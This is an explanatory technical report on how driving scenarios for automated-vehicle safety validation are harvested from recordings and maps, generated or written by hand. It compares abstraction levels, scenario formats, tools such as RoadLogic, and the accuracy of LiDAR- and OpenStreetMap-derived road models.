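# Driving scenarios from recorded data and driving scenarios written by hand: detail, cost and use in safety validation

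## What is a driving scenario, and where do scenarios come from?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might be the streets of one city, or motorways in dry weather. Developers test an ADS on real roads and in simulation, where the software drives a virtual car through a series of short situations. A scenario is a description of the road, road users and conditions in one such situation, and of how they develop. Some scenarios come from sensor recordings and maps of real places, and engineers write others by hand.

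### Why mileage alone does not settle the matter

Serious crashes are rare, so an ADS has to drive a long way in traffic before counting its crashes can show whether it is safe. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and traffic crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher.

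Their simplest case assumes a perfect record. If a system has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs n so large that this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

If F equals the human rate, the required distance is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it, and a single death along the way would increase that distance.

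Stronger claims require far more driving. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the system is 20% better than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same comparison for injuries takes less driving, 161 million miles.

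When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Detecting a difference that large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement, so the mileage evidence now exists for injuries. The evidence is still limited for deaths, because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

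But Waymo gathered those miles after release, by running a ride-hailing service, and describes the figures as retrospective. Before it puts a new software version on the road, the company relies on its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to drive in public without a human. Miles driven by an earlier version are weak support for a version that has not driven yet, and a company without a fleet has no such miles.

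Scenario-based testing concentrates on the rare situations that can tell a good system from a bad one. In *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) explain that the method leaves out the uneventful driving that makes up most of a motorway journey. It also leaves out common situations that are too easy to be informative, such as a faster car cutting in a long way ahead. The field has no agreed length for a scenario, but in their experience it is typically around 10 seconds. A developer can run thousands of scenarios in parallel, faster than real time, and include events that a test driver might wait years to meet.

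An EU regulation in force since August 2022 requires a minimum set of traffic scenarios where they are relevant to the system's operational design domain (ODD), according to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023). *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also lists UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, among the rules that base evaluation on scenarios.

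Scenario-based testing has a weakness that mileage testing does not, because a pass shows only that the system coped with that scenario. Traffic can produce an unlimited number of others, so no finite set of passes proves anything about the rest of the ODD. Riedmaier and colleagues say that one of the key challenges of the approach is getting from results on single scenarios to a statistical statement about safety in traffic. How hard this is depends a good deal on which scenarios are tested and where they came from.

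### What a scenario contains

In this example, a car on the main road of a T-junction (the bar of the T) is turning left into the side road. Traffic keeps to the right, so the car must cross the oncoming lane. The ADS under test controls this car, which makes it the ego vehicle. The situation is ordinary, but it matters for safety. In Waymo's human benchmark, collisions between vehicles at intersections are the largest group of injury crashes, with about 404 expected over the company's mileage. Rear-end collisions are the next largest, with 169.

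Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *On the Need for Multi-Level ADS Scenarios*, list five parts of a scenario. At the T-junction they might look like this:

- Road structure and geometry: two lanes on the main road, two on the side road, the angle at which they meet, and a gentle left-hand bend just beyond the junction.
- Traffic interactions: a car approaches in the opposite lane at 50 km/h, and the ego vehicle has to go ahead of it or wait.
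- Static objects: a delivery van stands at the left-hand kerb, a little past the side road.
- Weather conditions: light rain.
- Occlusions: because of the bend, the van hides the oncoming car from the ego vehicle until it is close.

Riedmaier and colleagues instead use a model with five layers: the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either (such as roadworks), objects and environment. Schütt and colleagues add a sixth for digital information, such as communication networks. Neither model gives occlusion its own layer, presumably because it follows from the positions of everything else. Moving the van three metres changes the occlusion, even though nobody has edited it directly. Occlusion is therefore easy to overlook when writing a scenario, but in this example it determines how much time the ego vehicle has to react.

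### The files that hold it

A simulator needs all this in machine-readable form, and two standards from the industry association ASAM each cover part of it. One of them, OpenDRIVE, describes the road. An OpenDRIVE file contains lanes, markings, signals and junctions, and attaches them to a reference line that runs along each road. At a junction it has a separate connecting road for every permitted movement, so the left turn in the example has its own road. According to ASAM (2026), the contents may be drawn by hand in an editor, converted from map data or taken from scans of real roads. The format is the same in all three cases, and a finished file may look equally precise whichever source was used.

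OpenSCENARIO stores what happens on that road. In its XML version, which ASAM (2026) updated in May, a file holds the vehicles and pedestrians, the weather, and a storyboard of actions with the conditions that trigger them. For example, the oncoming car might start to move when the ego vehicle is 60 metres from the junction. The file can instead give that car an exact trajectory, such as one from a recorded drive. A companion language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets an engineer describe a scenario more loosely, and the description need not refer to a particular map (ASAM, 2026). It could specify, for example, "a left turn across an oncoming car, at any T-junction".

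Road data often comes from a map made for some other purpose, such as OpenStreetMap (OSM), a free map that volunteers edit. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Elements* lists the map's building blocks as nodes (points), ways (lines or the outlines of areas) and relations (which link elements together). Each can have descriptive tags. In OSM, the T-junction is little more than lines that meet at a node, perhaps with tags for the speed limit and the number of lanes.

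A high-definition (HD) map is a machine-readable map with lane-level geometry, lane connections, markings and signs. In *Lanelet2* (2018), Poggenhans, Pauls and colleagues complained that the term has no precise definition and that people apply it to maps with little more than the position and number of lanes. For automated driving in city centres, they wanted much more detail, including cycle lanes and pavements, and accuracy within a few centimetres.

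Their own format builds the road out of lanelets. A lanelet is a short piece of lane with exactly one left and one right boundary, and Lanelet2's *Lanelet Primitives* specifies that the traffic rules do not change along it. Each lanelet links to the pieces beside it and the pieces it leads to, so the ADS can plan a route through the network. OSM and OpenDRIVE describe a road from a line along its course, so software has to work out the edges by measuring outward from that line, and inside a junction there is often no clear centre line to measure from. Lanelets record their edges directly, but for the left turn a person or program has to supply those edges, because drivers cross the middle of a junction by habit, without painted lines to follow.

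### Three sources, usually mixed

Klikovits and Arcaini distinguish three ways of obtaining scenarios. The first, harvesting, takes the information from the real world. For example, a car with cameras, laser scanners and satellite positioning drives through a T-junction, and software later cuts out the ten seconds around the left turn. The oncoming car in the resulting scenario moves as a real car did that day. Harvesting also includes taking only the road, without traffic, from an existing map such as OpenStreetMap (OSM).

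In generation, an algorithm creates a scenario under given constraints without copying one recorded event. For the T-junction, an engineer might allow the oncoming car any speed from 30 to 70 km/h and any starting distance from 40 to 120 metres, and have the program look for the combination that brings the two cars closest together. Klikovits and Arcaini describe this as search-based testing, which treats finding a revealing scenario as an optimisation problem. Such a search can also produce roads. In a 2021 competition, the entrants' programs generated road shapes that would make a simulated car run off the road.

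The third source of scenarios is design, where a person draws or writes an authored scenario from expert knowledge. An engineer who worries about the van at the kerb can include it even if no test car ever passed such a van. Design is the most direct way to create a situation that somebody has in mind, but it doesn't help with unforeseen ones.

Schütt and colleagues split the field into six categories instead. Extraction from recordings and creation by experts correspond closely to harvesting and design. The next three differ mainly in what the algorithm starts from. Generation starts from a new sequence of events, alteration from one finished scenario whose values it changes, and exploration from a range of permitted values that it searches. The sixth, aggregation, links these sources by grouping similar scenarios together. For example, software can collect two hundred recorded left turns,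 derive the range of speeds and gaps that drivers accept, and pass that range to a search algorithm.

Few scenarios come from a single source. To build the T-junction example, an engineer might take the road from OSM, use a program to generate the lanelets that the map lacks, and correct the corridor for the left turn. The oncoming car's path could come from a recording at a similar junction, and the engineer could then add the van by hand. A search algorithm could vary the oncoming car's speed and starting distance until the ego vehicle brakes late or fails to brake at all. Harvested data can also be used for a final check. Klikovits and Arcaini propose comparing generated road shapes with real ones from maps to see whether the generated ones are realistic.

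In the finished scenario, the road is harvested, the van is authored, and the speed that caused the trouble is generated. Asking where each part came from makes more sense than asking about the whole, because each part has its own weakness. The OSM road may be wrong, since the quality of volunteers' data varies greatly. Nobody has shown that a van ever stands at that kerb. On that bend, drivers may hardly ever reach the speed that the search found.

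The mix also affects how much the scenario describes. Klikovits and Arcaini argue that a scenario's source has a big impact on its abstraction level, meaning how much detail it specifies. Software can extract exact lane edges and markings automatically, whereas people working by hand tend to start with only basic map information because editing takes so long. If they are right, the time needed for editing, as well as engineering judgement, determines what the simulated car meets at the junction. Anyone basing a safety claim on such tests therefore needs to know which source gives which detail, at what cost, and whether any missing details could have made the system fail.

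## How detailed can a scenario be, and can it move between levels of detail?

Engineers use "abstraction level" in two senses. One is how precisely a description specifies what happens, from a plain sentence to the exact position of every car at every moment. The other is how much detail a map of the road includes, from three lines that meet at a point to individual potholes. A scenario can be very detailed in one sense and have little detail in the other.

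### Scenario levels: from a sentence to exact values

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) examines ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, and finds that different stages of development make contradictory demands on a scenario. Experts who assess hazards at the start need plain language. Engineers who write technical requirements need quantities with permitted ranges, such as a following distance in metres. Testers need exact values so that they can repeat a test. The paper therefore proposes three levels of scenario: functional for the hazard experts, logical for the engineers and concrete for the testers. Other researchers later added the abstract scenario, between functional and logical.

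At the T-junction, the four levels might look like this:

- Functional: "A car turning left has to give way to an oncoming car that a parked van hides." People can discuss this sentence, but a simulator cannot run it.
- Abstract: the same idea as formal constraints. The road is any T-junction, one car turns left across the path of another, and a van blocks the line of sight between them as the turn begins.
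- Logical: a list of parameters with ranges. The oncoming car starts 40 to 120 metres from the junction and drives at 30 to 70 km/h, and the van stands 2 to 10 metres past the side road.
- Concrete: one value for each parameter, such as 80 metres, 50 km/h and 4 metres.

*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) expresses the step from a logical scenario (LS) to a concrete one (CS) in symbols:

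$$LS = \{(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])\}, \qquad CS = \{(\psi_i, x_i)\} \ \text{ with } \ x_i \in [a_i, b_i]$$

Each ψᵢ is a parameter, such as the oncoming car's speed. Its range runs from aᵢ to bᵢ, and xᵢ is its value in one test. With steps of 10 metres, 5 km/h and 2 metres, the ranges above give 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 concrete scenarios, and finer steps give more.

Some combinations of parameter values may be impossible. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the OpenSCENARIO DSL documentation, gives the example of a car that drives at 5 km/h for 2 seconds. The car covers 2.8 metres, so an author who sets the distance separately will probably ask for something that cannot happen. To account for this, Menzel and colleagues let a logical scenario include conditions that link its parameters. But the OpenSCENARIO XML standard left out such conditions, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*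 (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025).

Abstract scenarios have a separate history, which Neurohr and colleagues trace to a formal logic for motorway traffic from 2011. The term was first defined in 2021, and OpenSCENARIO DSL adopted it a year later. In practice, only the listed parameters vary in a logical scenario, whereas everything may vary in an abstract one unless a constraint rules it out.

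Using a formula to describe a set of scenarios can save a lot of writing. Suppose the oncoming driver can either brake or hold speed at each of n moments, which makes 2ⁿ possible sequences, or 1,024 for ten moments. Neurohr and colleagues prove that one formula of constant size can cover a set like this, while a logical scenario for it has to grow in proportion to 2ⁿ. They expect the two kinds of scenario to be equally expressive in practice, so the formula's advantage is mainly that it takes less effort to write. That could still be decisive in cities. Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *TSC2CARLA* that in the worst case no manageable set of logical scenarios can cover a complex ODD.

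Tests are harder to generate from an abstract scenario than from a logical one. Software can draw thousands of value sets from a logical scenario within seconds. To get a single test from an abstract scenario, it has to solve a system of constraints, and there is no general method for solving constraints written in some logics.

The term "concrete scenario" has two meanings. In what ASAM calls an attribute-level concrete scenario, the author sets every value, such as the oncoming car's starting speed, and a driver model computes the car's movement. A trajectory-level concrete scenario contains the car's position at every moment, as a recording does. The car may brake in response to the ego vehicle if a driver model controls it, but not if its trajectory is fixed.

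### Map levels: from a graph to a pothole

In 2021, Klikovits and Arcaini proposed a multi-level scenario model, without an implementation. The model has five levels for the road. The table shows them for the T-junction, with invented figures.

| Map level | What is fixed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Road network | Three local roads meet at one point, without a zebra crossing | The angles, the bend and the number of lanes |
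| Geometric | The side road joins at a right angle, the main road bends left just beyond it, and each road has two lanes | Lane widths and the exact edges of the road |
| Road | Each lane is 3.25 metres wide and has boundaries and markings | The path of the left turn and the links between lanes |
| Navigation | Lanelets cover all six permitted movements, with signs and right of way | The road surface and the look of the place |
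| Full detail | The asphalt is worn and there is a pothole in the oncoming lane | Nothing that a simulator needs to reproduce the road |

Klikovits and Arcaini expect the navigation level to be enough for most simulators, unless the test involves image recognition. A test of the ego vehicle's cameras needs the full detail level. The van is not in the table because it is not part of the map. They worked out levels only for the road, for lack of space, but wanted similar ones for traffic, static objects, weather and occlusions.

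Sources of scenarios start at different map levels. Sensor recordings start at full detail, since cameras and laser scanners capture surfaces and markings. Online maps often start at the road level, so somebody has to add the lanelets. A person designing by hand starts at the geometric or road level. The road level seems too detailed a classification for OpenStreetMap, because its junctions have no lane edges and so belong at the geometric level by Klikovits and Arcaini's own definitions.

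A scenario's level of detail also tends to depend on its source. Recordings are concrete, and engineers usually generalise from them to create logical scenarios. Experts tend to write abstract scenarios, which often express general knowledge such as traffic rules.

ASAM's definition of abstraction applies to both kinds of detail. A description is more abstract when it permits more situations and more concrete when it permits fewer. Choosing 50 km/h from a range of speeds makes it more concrete, and so does adding a pothole. But either can be specified without the other, so a laser scan of the T-junction can be the setting for a logical scenario, and an exact recorded trajectory can run on a map with hardly any detail.

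### Going down: where do the missing values come from?

Moving a scenario to a more detailed level means adding information it does not contain. If the T-junction is described only at the geometric level, somebody has to choose its lane widths, and real junctions with many different widths would fit the description equally well.

The width can come from a standard, such as the design guidelines for that type of road. Constraints also narrow the choice, because the edges of two lane sections must meet where they join. If neither determines the width, software can sample a value from a plausible range. The corridor for the left turn requires a similar decision. Some tools fill in these details automatically, but the result is still only one of many possible junctions.

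Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019), in *From Functional to Logical Scenarios*, automated this kind of refinement for German motorways. They started from functional scenarios written in a fixed vocabulary of keywords such as "car" and "follow". For each keyword, their tool added the parameters that the OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO formats require. It then added rules about how the objects are arranged, such as which car is in which lane, and how the parameter values depend on each other. For example, a car approaching another must be faster. The length of a hill crest depends on its radius and the slopes on either side, so the tool calculated it from the German design standard.

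The tool gave each parameter a valid default value and wrote files that the simulator could run directly. It also saved the rules separately so that a later program could choose other values without breaking them, which made the output a basis for logical scenarios too.

To test it, Menzel and colleagues generated more than 10,000 functional scenarios, far too many to inspect, and picked 30 that covered nine test goals. All 30 ran as specified. They do not call this a formal evaluation, and their task was much easier than the T-junction. Each road was a single stretch of motorway, and the simulator controlled every vehicle, so no ADS could disrupt the planned sequence by braking unexpectedly. The rules were part of the program's source code, which would be harder to maintain for city driving because it involves many more rules.

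They also warn that a badly chosen constraint can exclude relevant scenarios. At the T-junction, a constraint that everyone obeys parking restrictions might remove the van, which is the reason for the test.

### RoadLogic

Abstract scenarios leave more to fill in, because they may contain no parameter list. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents RoadLogic, an open-source tool that turns abstract scenarios in OpenSCENARIO DSL into concrete simulations. In the paper's main example, a car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane. It passes the other car on the left and ends up 5 to 10 metres in front, again in the same lane. The description contains no trajectories or speeds.

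RoadLogic first converts the description into an automaton, a chart of the stages of the manoeuvre and the conditions for passing from one to the next. A solver then looks for a rough plan that meets these conditions in order. It uses answer set programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the solver finds combinations that satisfy all of them. The solver treats the road as a grid of cells, each one metre long and one lane wide, and time as a series of steps of, say, one second. If no plan meets the conditions within a given number of time steps, the solver adds another time step and continues.

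The plan gives each car a series of waypoints. A motion planner, the component of an ADS that works out a path and speed, drives the simulated cars through these waypoints along trajectories that real vehicles could follow. The simulation runs in CommonRoad, an open framework for testing motion planners. A monitor then compares the cars' movements with the automaton. If the simulation fails this check, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

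Some of the added detail comes from rules built into the tool, not written in the description. These rules forbid cars from stopping once they are moving, changing lanes in consecutive steps or colliding. Bartocci and colleagues leave open which such rules a scenario's author should have to write out and which a tool should apply to every scenario.

RoadLogic was tested on seven descriptions: following a car, overtaking, three variations on overtaking, changing lanes and avoiding a parked vehicle. In the basic mode, where the solver chose all the details, RoadLogic made ten simulations from each description, and all 70 complied with their descriptions. Most descriptions took minutes, and running the simulation usually accounted for most of that time. The exception was an overtaking manoeuvre in which the slower car had to keep its lane. Planning took longest there because two successive lane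 changes required a longer plan.

All 70 simulations complied, but they had little variety because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. Bartocci and colleagues then sampled inputs such as the starting distances 50 times for each description. This made the simulations much more varied, but some no longer complied, other attempts timed out, and computing times rose. The overtaking manoeuvre with the fixed lane often timed out.

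The compliance check could miss a mistake in translating the description into an automaton, because the planner and the monitor both rely on that automaton. Bartocci and colleagues reduced this risk by also inspecting the simulations by eye.

One simulation met every condition in a description of overtaking, but no one would call the result overtaking. The faster car moved into the left lane and got ahead, and then the slower car moved into the left lane behind it. The description required the two cars to be in the same lane in the right order, but it didn't specify that the slower car should stay where it was. Similarly, an author who writes only that a van stands at the kerb of the T-junction could get a simulation in which the van hides nothing.

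The published version of RoadLogic cannot produce the T-junction scenario. Supporting roads other than motorways needs further research, and every car has to start from a standstill, but the oncoming car in this scenario should already be moving. RoadLogic also supports only part of OpenSCENARIO DSL.

Two other tools from 2026 run the language in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (2026) translates its definitions into CARLA behaviours. *OSC2Runner* (2026) argues that RoadLogic's external solver causes delays that disrupt the simulator's step-by-step timing. But in the process Bartocci and colleagues describe, the solver finishes before the simulation begins, so the delay should only lengthen preparation.

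### Going up: computing a summary

A detailed scenario already contains the information needed for a more abstract description, but not necessarily in a usable form. A lanelet map of the T-junction contains at least twelve lanelets: one into and one out of the junction for each of the three roads, and six that cross it. The file may not include the word "T-junction" or the number of roads. If it doesn't, software has to follow the links between lanelets and group the outer six into three roads.

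Software can calculate the radius of the bend by working out a centre line from the points on the lane boundaries and measuring how much its direction changes over a given distance. If the road turns through 30 degrees over 60 metres, for example, the radius is about 115 metres.

Two correct programs should produce the same value for that radius, but they can fill in a missing lane width differently without either being wrong. Nobody, however, can recover the lane width or the position of the pothole from a summary such as "T-junction with a bend". Klikovits and Arcaini therefore want a scenario to keep its high-level information alongside the details, so that users can switch to the level that suits the task.

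Summarising the traffic takes more judgement than summarising the road. ASAM advises engineers to identify which relations make a concrete scenario special and write them down as constraints. Suppose the ego vehicle braked late in a recorded left turn. The cause may have been a van, a short gap or a wet road, and each explanation leads to a different abstract scenario and a different set of tests.

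Some of this work can be automated. In *Collection of Requirements and Model-based Approach for Scenario Description* (2021), Braun, Ries and colleagues used a recording of a junction where the ego vehicle turned left and stopped to give way to another car. Their software reduced each road user's movements to a list of manoeuvres, such as "stop", "standstill" and "turn left", with a condition for ending each one. A simulator then reproduced the scene from these lists and the road map, without the recorded trajectories.

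The simulated paths and the ego vehicle's speed closely resembled the originals. Braun and colleagues compared only one example, using plots, and say that more complex scenarios need a better extraction algorithm or manual help. Their description of a turn does not refer to a particular junction, so the same behaviour can run at another one. An engineer could take a recorded left turn and try it at the T-junction with the van.

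Engineers can also combine many recordings into one logical scenario, but a separate range for each value doesn't show how the values depend on each other. Drivers may accept a 40-metre gap when the oncoming car is slow but insist on 100 metres when it is fast. Separate ranges for gap and speed would permit a 40-metre gap in front of a fast car, even if no driver in the data had accepted one. Menzel and colleagues made a similar point in 2019 about overtaking, where data can supply a range of speeds for each car but somebody has to add the condition that the overtaking car is faster.

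### Finding scenarios, and searching for failures

The missing summaries matter most when a developer searches thousands of files for, say, every T-junction with a bend and one lane in each direction. If the files contain only lane boundaries, software has to calculate the shape of every road before it can find the matches. Klikovits and Arcaini wrote that scenario databases at the time offered at best manually added keyword tags and text descriptions, and they considered these clearly insufficient.

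*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, stores summaries with the scenarios by adding structured information about location, roadside features, road users and the ego vehicle to more than 500 CommonRoad files. A language model translates a user's request into search terms for these fields. In 200 test requests, the first result was suitable 92.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary keyword search. For the top five results, the figures were 96.5% and 86.0%. The language model took about 22 seconds per request, while keyword search was almost instantaneous. Both methods searched the same database, so the comparison shows the benefit of interpreting the request better but does not measure how much the added information helps.

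Software can also search for an abstract scenario by checking whether a recording satisfies a set of constraints. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) finds scenarios in recorded drives using descriptions in temporal logic, a formal language for how relations change over time. Neurohr and colleagues consider logical scenarios unsuitable for this kind of search, because the software would have to find parameters and driver models that reproduce the whole recorded movement. For an abstract scenario, it only has to check whether the constraints hold, for instance whether the van was between the two cars as the turn began. Möhlmann and Sieper (2019) point out in *Abstract Scenarios DB Design* that the recording must first be described in the same terms as the scenario. For example, coordinates have to be converted into "car", "van" and "left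 turn".

Search-based testing could also benefit from using several levels of detail. The search normally uses only one map, and if that map was a poor choice, varying the speeds and starting positions will not help. Klikovits and Arcaini suggest searching over simple road shapes first, then adding traffic only to the promising ones, and then adding rain or fog if the ego vehicle gets into difficulty but does not quite fail.

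At the T-junction, the algorithm might first vary the bend, then the van's position and finally the weather. This could avoid many detailed simulations, but the early steps could also discard the wrong roads, such as a gentle bend that looks harmless until a van is added. Klikovits and Arcaini did not report an experiment showing how often this happens.

Later tools implement parts of what the multi-level model would need. PlannerForge stores high-level information for searching, and RoadLogic adds detail to traffic on simple roads. For maps, *Simulative Performance Analysis of an AD Function with Road Network Variation* (2023) draws on earlier work that generates OpenDRIVE files automatically from simpler road descriptions.

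None of these tools maintains all five map levels of a scenario and keeps them consistent. If an engineer straightens the bend at the geometric level, the lanelets have to change too, and the van may no longer hide the oncoming car. If the engineer moves the lanelets instead, the database may still list a bend that no longer exists.

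## What detail do sensor recordings and existing maps supply, and what do they miss?

Klikovits and Arcaini consider it "easy to automatically harvest" road shapes, lane markings and boundaries from sensor recordings and online maps. But a recording consists of measurements, such as camera images and laser points, while a simulator needs lanes whose edges meet, links from each lane to the next, and a position for every road user at every moment. Turning the measurements into a valid model takes several steps, and each can introduce errors.

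### From a recording to a scenario

In *Automatic Odometry-Less OpenDRIVE Generation From Sparse Point Clouds*, Eisemann and Maucher (2023) built digital models of German motorways from the recordings of a single LiDAR sensor on the front of a Porsche Cayenne. LiDAR measures distances with a laser. The process has five steps: locating the car, tracking the other vehicles, finding the lanes, fitting curves to them and exporting the files.

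Localisation comes first, because the sensors measure everything relative to the car. Suppose the car is at (X, Y) on the map, with a heading θ measured anticlockwise from the x-axis. A laser point d metres ahead of the car and w metres to its left then has these map coordinates:

$$x = X + d\cos\theta - w\sin\theta, \qquad y = Y + d\sin\theta + w\cos\theta$$

An error in the car's position shifts every point by the same amount, while an error in its heading shifts distant points more. A heading error of one degree moves a kerb 30 metres ahead by about half a metre.

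Eisemann and Maucher's satellite positioning was accurate to within 5 cm, but such systems need a good signal. Software can also work out the car's path by matching each laser scan to earlier ones, although small errors add up along the route. In *FlexMap Fusion*, Leitenstern, Sauerbeck and colleagues (2024) mapped a route around a university campus near Munich this way. They then stretched the result to fit a satellite track at ten points chosen by hand, but the two tracks still differed by 1.08 metres on average. They say an HD map must be accurate to within 10 to 20 cm.

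Software then detects each road user, draws a box around it in every frame and links the boxes over time to form tracks. The boxes shift slightly between frames even when the road user doesn't, so the software usually smooths the tracks, which can also remove real behaviour. The tracks in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, were smoothed using both earlier and later frames. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, argue that this smoothing suppresses abrupt braking and delays in moving off at traffic lights.

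To check, they filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter. When a taxi stood behind a human-driven car at a red light, it set off about 2 seconds after that car, a shorter gap than any in the Waymo data. They observed only seven such cases, and the Waymo clips date from before 2021, so newer driving software might explain this difference, but it cannot explain a similar one for human drivers. In the Waymo data, the second car in a queue set off 2.89 seconds after the first on average, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older study based on traffic cameras. Smoothing remains a plausible cause, but the data also come from different places and years, which could explain the discrepancy too.

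Eisemann and Maucher found the lanes by using the fact that road paint reflects laser light better than asphalt. Their software estimated the road surface, kept the highly reflective points near it and deleted any with fewer than four neighbours within half a metre. It then grouped the remaining points into markings and fitted a straight line to each one. It searched along that line in three-metre steps to find the next marking, and joined the markings into a lane line.

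Errors at this stage can be larger than a slight shift. A stray reflection can look like paint, and a lorry can hide a marking from the sensor. If the software misses a whole line, it may record two lanes as one.

Curve fitting replaces the points with smooth curves. A single cubic curve cannot follow a long, winding road, so Eisemann and Maucher divided the road into 100-metre segments and fitted a cubic curve to each. Segments fitted separately may not quite meet, and a sudden jump or kink can make the simulator's model of vehicle movement fail. To prevent this, they extended each fit into the neighbouring segments by an eighth of a segment's length and gave extra weight to the markings at the ends. This removed most of the jumps.

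The export step writes the result to OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO files. The OpenDRIVE file must specify where each lane leads, including lanes that the sensor recorded only in part. Eisemann and Maucher had trouble with motorway entry and exit lanes for this reason. If a link between lanes is missing, a simulated car cannot follow a route that depends on it, though the road may still look complete in a picture.

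Eisemann and Maucher checked the resulting roads against HD maps from a separate research project, using 44.8 km of driving over the same stretch of motorway on four occasions. The reference lines were 23.8 cm apart on average, with a root mean square error (RMSE) of 30.3 cm. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. They conclude that their maps meet a Taiwanese limit of 30 cm for HD maps. The average error is within that limit, but the RMSE is slightly above it.

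### A motorway from LiDAR and OpenStreetMap

A car's sensors measure only the roads near its route. *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zhao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the motorway from a roof-mounted LiDAR and the ramps, which the car never drove, from OpenStreetMap (OSM).

Their software also divides the motorway into windows of about 100 metres. In each window, it takes the points on the left edge of the road and fits a cubic curve, which becomes the reference line of the OpenDRIVE road. Two equations describe the curve:

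$$u = a_0 + a_1 p + a_2 p^2 + a_3 p^3, \qquad v = b_0 + b_1 p + b_2 p^2 + b_3 p^3$$

Here p runs from 0 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end. The coordinates u and v are measured from the start of the segment, with the u axis pointing in the road's initial direction, so u is roughly the distance forward and v the distance sideways. The fit determines the eight coefficients. A separate cubic describes the road's height, based on the median height of nearby measurements.

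The lane boundaries are harder to find because the LiDAR detects only scattered points on the markings. For each point, the software finds the closest place on the reference line and measures the sideways distance from there, called the lateral offset. On a three-lane road, the offsets might gather around 0.5, 4, 7.5 and 11 metres. A clustering method called K-means sorts them into such groups. It has to know the number of groups in advance, so the software tries different numbers, up to six, and keeps the one that separates the groups most clearly. It then fits another cubic to each group, which gives the boundary's offset t at a distance s along the road:

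$$t(s) = a + bs + cs^2 + ds^3$$

This works well if every line is visible. But if traffic hid the line at 4 metres, the software would probably find three groups and produce one lane 7 metres wide.

The software finds ramps by searching OSM for connecting roads close to the car's route. It smooths the line that OSM gives for each ramp and places lane boundaries at equal distances on either side. The direction of the OSM line determines whether the ramp is an entry or an exit.

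The number of lanes on each stretch of OSM road comes from the first of these sources that is available:

1. the tag for the number of lanes in the direction of travel
2. the tag for the total number of lanes
3. the tag that lists the permitted turns lane by lane
4. a default of three lanes for a motorway, two for a trunk or primary road, and one for anything else.

The software then infers the number of lanes on a ramp from the change in the motorway's lane count nearby, with a minimum of one. If the motorway gains two lanes at an entry, the ramp gets two lanes. A missing tag can make this inference wrong. Suppose a motorway goes from two lanes to one after an exit, but the one-lane stretch has no lane tags. The software gives that stretch the default of three lanes, so it calculates a gain where the road loses a lane. The finished file does not show that the number was a guess unless somebody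 records this separately.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six motorway sequences. They compared the boundaries in the finished map with the road edges and lane markings in the LiDAR data.

| Boundary | Mean RMSE | Median RMSE | Range over the six sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge | 0.596 m | 0.476 m | 0.099–1.235 m |
| Lane boundary | 0.883 m | 0.996 m | 0.262–1.114 m |
| Overall | 0.740 m | 0.717 m | 0.356–1.115 m |

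The mean error for lane boundaries, 0.883 metres, is about a quarter of the 3.5-metre lane width given in the German rules that Eisemann and Maucher cite. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of that lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the map puts the boundary 0.883 metres too close, a correctly positioned car appears to be over the line.

These figures also leave out some errors, because they measure only how closely the curves follow the LiDAR points that the software used to build the map. If poor localisation had put the whole motorway two metres too far north, the map and the points would have shifted together and the measured error would have stayed the same. The figures also exclude the ramps, which had no LiDAR points and which Zhao and colleagues checked by eye on satellite images. Eisemann and Maucher's comparison with separate maps is stronger evidence of accuracy, although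 it covers only the reference line and a different set of roads.

### Which tests can tolerate such errors?

Tests of route choice or safe following distance could tolerate an error of 0.7 metres, because they depend mainly on positions along the road. The same error is too large for a lane-keeping test, because it is as large as the deviations the test is meant to detect. Cut-in tests are also sensitive to such errors. If another car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, shifting the lane boundary by 0.9 metres changes the moment the car crosses it by 0.9 seconds, which could decide whether the ego vehicle brakes in time.

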